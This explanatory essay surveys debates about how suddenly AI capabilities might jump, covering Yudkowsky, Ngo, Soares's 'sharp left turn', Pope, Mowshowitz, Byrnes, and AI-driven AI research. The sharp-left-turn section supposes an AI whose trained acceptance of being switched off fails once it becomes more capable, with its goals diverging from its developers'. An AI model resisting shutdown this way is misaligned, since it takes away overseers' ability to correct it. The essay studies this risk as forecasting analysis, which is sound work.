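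Ngo then argued that Yudkowsky's position had an odd implication. Suppose AI becomes better at research than a person at the 10th percentile of human intelligence before it has general intelligence. That person has general intelligence, and their brain works much like Einstein's, so it would be strange if the AI then got stuck in the small gap between that person and Einstein. Yudkowsky replied that AI without general intelligence would probably get stuck below both of them. He also thought it would be quite weird to have a long period in which AIs could converse like people and run their own companies but still weren't much good at science.

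Ngo and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a test to compare their predictions. Ngo proposed giving people an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky said the comparison was unfair because GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook. He also said that rearranging sentences about economics had no more to do with scientific talent than a calculator's arithmetic does. He wouldn't have been much impressed even by well-reviewed papers from an AI, because he thinks many published papers contribute nothing. Ngo thought this position was reasonable but noted that it made their predictions harder to compare.

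Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing about mathematics. Ngo predicted that it would be like Go, in that AI could do it without deep thought. Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go. He commented that he could easily imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, before AI became capable of destroying the world. He could not as easily imagine an AI designing molecular factories before that point.

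AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in the rest of science. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the competition's graders confirmed a gold-medal score. OpenAI claimed the same score for one of its models but had chosen the graders itself. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hasn't released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A Lean proof guarantees that the reasoning is valid, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem and whether the theorem is important.

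Claims about laboratory science are harder to verify. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. But a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, so it isn't clear how much the model contributed.

This pattern doesn't settle the argument, because both men expected mathematics to come first. The success of language models counts against Yudkowsky's doubts about scaling, but today's models aren't a clean test of them, because developers have added kinds of training that GPT-3 never had, such as reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning.

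Yudkowsky also said in 2021 that if language models did produce correct scientific papers, his main guess would be that their shallow learning had by then added up to something deep. He couldn't rule out a skilled scientist that had "10,000 shallow thoughts per minute" instead of one deep thought an hour, but it would surprise him. So a successful AI scientist would support Ngo if its thinking were shallow and Yudkowsky if it were deep, but the two didn't agree on a way to tell which it was.

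### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts a "sharp left turn", his name for the kind of jump they both feared. He thinks a team will at some point train an AI that generalises far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. In his view, it will probably not need specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for good rocket engineers.

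Soares expects the AI's alignment, meaning how well its aims match what its developers want, to fail at the same moment. He compares this to human evolution. Selection for apes that left more descendants produced hunger and a desire for sex. When the apes' human descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal. They went on enjoying food, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

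Soares thinks capabilities generalise better than the intended goals do because many different tasks require the same skills of accurate thinking. An AI that improves at any of these tasks therefore tends to develop the same general skills. But those skills work equally well for almost any goal, so nothing comparable pushes the AI towards the goals its developers intended. Good behaviour before a large gain in capability therefore wouldn't reassure him. He imagines a team that easily trains its AI in games to accept being switched off, then sees the training fail once the AI becomes much more capable. He concedes that his view is inconvenient to test, since sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late.

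The turn doesn't require an AI to rewrite itself. Humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own minds, and Soares is imagining a difference like the one between humans and chimpanzees. His main evidence that the turn will be sudden is that when natural selection, the only process known to have produced such intelligence, did so, the abilities of living things rose sharply, including how fast and high they could fly and how much they could carry.

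Yudkowsky's earlier inference from hominin brains had the same weakness, because those curves bent long after our brains stopped growing. Soares knows that some people credit culture instead, but he chooses not to debate this.

### What death erases

Quintin Pope's argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* starts from the fact that death erases what a brain has learned. In most species, each generation learns a great deal but passes on almost nothing except a slight change in the genome. Humans found a way to keep some of that learning by teaching their children.

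Brains learn so much faster than genomes change that culture can outpace biological evolution even if it passes on only a small fraction of what each brain learns. Pope estimates that a brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates per generation. If culture keeps one part in 10,000, that leaves 120,000 updates for every step of selection. He concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. This assumes that a brain's update is worth at least as much as a step of selection, which Pope thinks likely but doesn't measure.

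We can add selection to the earlier example of a group that passes on its skills. Each learner works out 1,000 useful things in its lifetime, and selection adds one thing per generation to what learners know at birth. Adults also pass on a fixed share of everything they learned, including what they learned from their own parents.

| Share passed on | What adults know in generation 100 | What adults know in generation 1,000 |
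| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| 10 per cent | about 1,210 | about 2,110 |
| 90 per cent | about 10,100 | about 11,000 |
| 99 per cent | about 63,500 | about 101,000 |
| Everything | 100,100 | 1,001,000 |

Learners that pass on 10 per cent gain about 110 extra things, and after that they improve no faster than learners that pass on nothing. If most of the learning is lost each time, inheritance gives a fixed gain instead of continuing growth. This suggests an answer to the objection to Pope that many animals learn from their parents but have never built a civilisation.

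The large gain from passing on 99 per cent instead of 90 also gives Yudkowsky some support, because gradual improvement in copying could produce what looks like a threshold. Real knowledge also helps people learn and teach, as writing did, which would make the change even sharper.

Pope thinks AI developers have no similar waste to recover. They put most of their computation into one large model, whereas evolution spread its computation over countless short-lived brains. Developers do usually start a new model from random parameters, which discards the computation used to train the last one. But if each model uses four times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier models together used a third as much as the new one (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on). Reusing all that work would give developers a one-time gain of a third, compared with the 100,000-fold increase that Pope attributes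 to culture.

He also disputes Soares's claim that abilities will suddenly become more general. He thinks humans can do so many different things because science and teaching gave each generation broader material to learn from, not because of a small change in the brain. If so, AI would need a similar expansion of its training data before it became much more general.

### How much one example can tell us

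Pope's essay, which won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, concludes that evolution has no place in forecasts of the pace of AI if we understand why human progress sped up and the same cause is absent from AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He argued that if civilisation had instead taken millions of years of slow, steady progress, everyone would count that as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI. The history we actually had must therefore count at least a little against expecting gradual progress.

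Soares believes that powerful learning systems tend to go through sudden jumps in capability. Pope replies that the human jump supports this only if it would have been unlikely without such a tendency, and he thinks culture made it almost certain anyway.

Suppose someone gives the general tendency a 50 per cent chance before looking at human history, and thinks the human jump would have had a 1 per cent chance of happening without either this tendency or Pope's cultural mechanism. If they reject Pope's explanation completely, the jump should raise their estimate for the tendency to 99 per cent. If they are sure he is right, their estimate should stay at 50 per cent. If they are 80 per cent confident in his explanation, it should rise to about 55 per cent.

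Human history provides some evidence, as Mowshowitz says, but Pope is right that this evidence is weak for anyone who finds the cultural explanation convincing. The history of brains makes that explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows exactly what allowed our ancestors to start accumulating culture. It could have been a change in the brain that mattered in other ways too.

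Pope allows that rapid progress is possible and names two ways it could happen: AI systems could contribute to AI research, or they could collect new data that teaches them useful skills. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump in capability and easier to study as they happen. Mowshowitz finds them suspiciously similar to human culture, in which people also work out how to train each other and prepare lessons for their children. He adds that if AI took a few years to go from helping with research to far exceeding people, the change would still be very sharp compared with the centuries of industrial civilisation.

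### Learning without a teacher or an answer key

AI developers also waste more of what their models learn than Pope's comparison suggests. A model that works out a clever method in one conversation usually starts the next without it, unless someone has saved a note. The loss may not be enormous when measured in computation. If a company uses as much computation to run its models as to train them, saving everything they learn in use would at most double the computation that contributes to lasting learning. But a model that could keep building on its own discoveries might learn things that no amount of training on existing text could teach it.

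*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) centers on this possibility. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but still expects a break. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, likewise improved by playing against itself for longer.

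Byrnes says open-ended progress of this kind requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on those. He thinks Pope explains the first well, since both humans and language models can pass on ideas in large quantities, but neglects the other two. An AI that only generates ideas can still help people who select and build on them. An AI that does all three could go far beyond what people know today, as people have gone far beyond what the ancient Egyptians knew.

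Selection is easy when something outside the learner can check the answer. The rules of chess determine who has won, and the software Lean can check a proof. No such checker exists for military strategy, law or running a business. People manage in these fields partly through experiments and partly through what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas fit together and make sense. Mathematicians developed nearly all of modern mathematics using discernment, without proof-checking software, and their discernment improved with practice.

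This suggests that AI's recent progress in mathematics may have come before similar progress in science because computers can check proofs, whether or not mathematics needs less depth. If so, even spectacular mathematical results would be poor evidence that models are about to make similar progress in fields where computers can't check the results.

Pope's second route to rapid progress relies on new data, and Byrnes thinks Pope understates the role of discernment here. Scientists need discernment to decide which data would be useful and what the results mean. Some make far more lasting progress than others from the same number of measurements, and sometimes the answer is already in published papers that nobody has analysed well. Natural selection works without understanding, but only on problems that allow a huge amount of trial and error.

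In January 2025 he accepted that language models had some discernment, and that unreleased ones might already have more. But public models lacked a way to make their selections accumulate. A person who notices that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and textbook writers can leave it out of the next edition. A model could make such a correction only within its current context, unless its developers made it in the next round of training. Researchers have since developed methods for continual learning to try to close this gap.

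In place of the comparison with evolution, Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev who built humans 100,000 years ago, left them alone and came back today. She would be astonished. Pope could answer that she had missed a one-off event, the start of culture. But Byrnes expects that she would be even more astonished if she left for another 100,000 years, because people are still generating, selecting and building on ideas. If he is right, AI trained on our culture has the results of this process but not necessarily the ability to continue it.

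Byrnes is less sure how sudden the break would be. He thinks it could come in a single training run with a better learning algorithm, but he would bet on a slower change, perhaps over a couple of years. The extra time doesn't reassure him much, because he expects people to waste it.

### AI systems that do AI research

Unlike natural selection and gradient descent, AI systems that improve AI could search with foresight, as human researchers do. They could reject a bad idea before testing it, or continue through months of poor results if a theory predicted a later gain. AlphaEvolve already has a little of this foresight because a language model proposes the changes it tests.

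AI systems could help design their successors. Pope thinks we should judge this possibility from current AI development, because it has no counterpart in human evolution. People took over the planet without being able to redesign their own brains.

Yudkowsky has long argued that self-improving AI could become extremely capable. In an earlier conversation in the same series, he told Ngo that in his debates with Robin Hanson around 2008 he had concentrated on self-improvement and overlooked the duller possibility that people would make rapid progress by using far more computing power. He maintains that his argument was about how far AI would go after it became capable enough, not how it would reach human level. Ngo concluded that even a sound argument about one mechanism can mislead people if something else happens first.

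Self-improvement speeds up only if AI gets better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes a year, and each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. The doublings then take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on, and even an endless series of them would fit into five years. Shortages of chips or electricity would slow progress long before that, but until then it would be extremely fast. If each doubling instead takes 25 per cent longer than the last, the tenth takes more than seven years. A modest difference in how quickly problems get harder can therefore determine whether progress accelerates sharply or slows down, and we can't estimate how quickly they get harder from the history of brains.

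Experiments also take time. If a project needs one week of thought and three weeks of training runs, an AI that thinks instantly shortens it from four weeks to three. It could save more time by using discernment, in Byrnes's sense, to choose better experiments or learn more from each one.

Much of the evidence about how much AI research is now done by AI comes from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed.

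The real effect could be smaller, because Claude's work takes time and people have to check it, or larger, if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead. Even if Claude's share of the work rises steadily, progress could accelerate suddenly, because most of the gain in speed comes as that share nears 100 per cent. But the last few per cent may be the hardest to hand over. They probably include deciding which questions deserve months of computing time, and it can take years to find out whether the choice was right.
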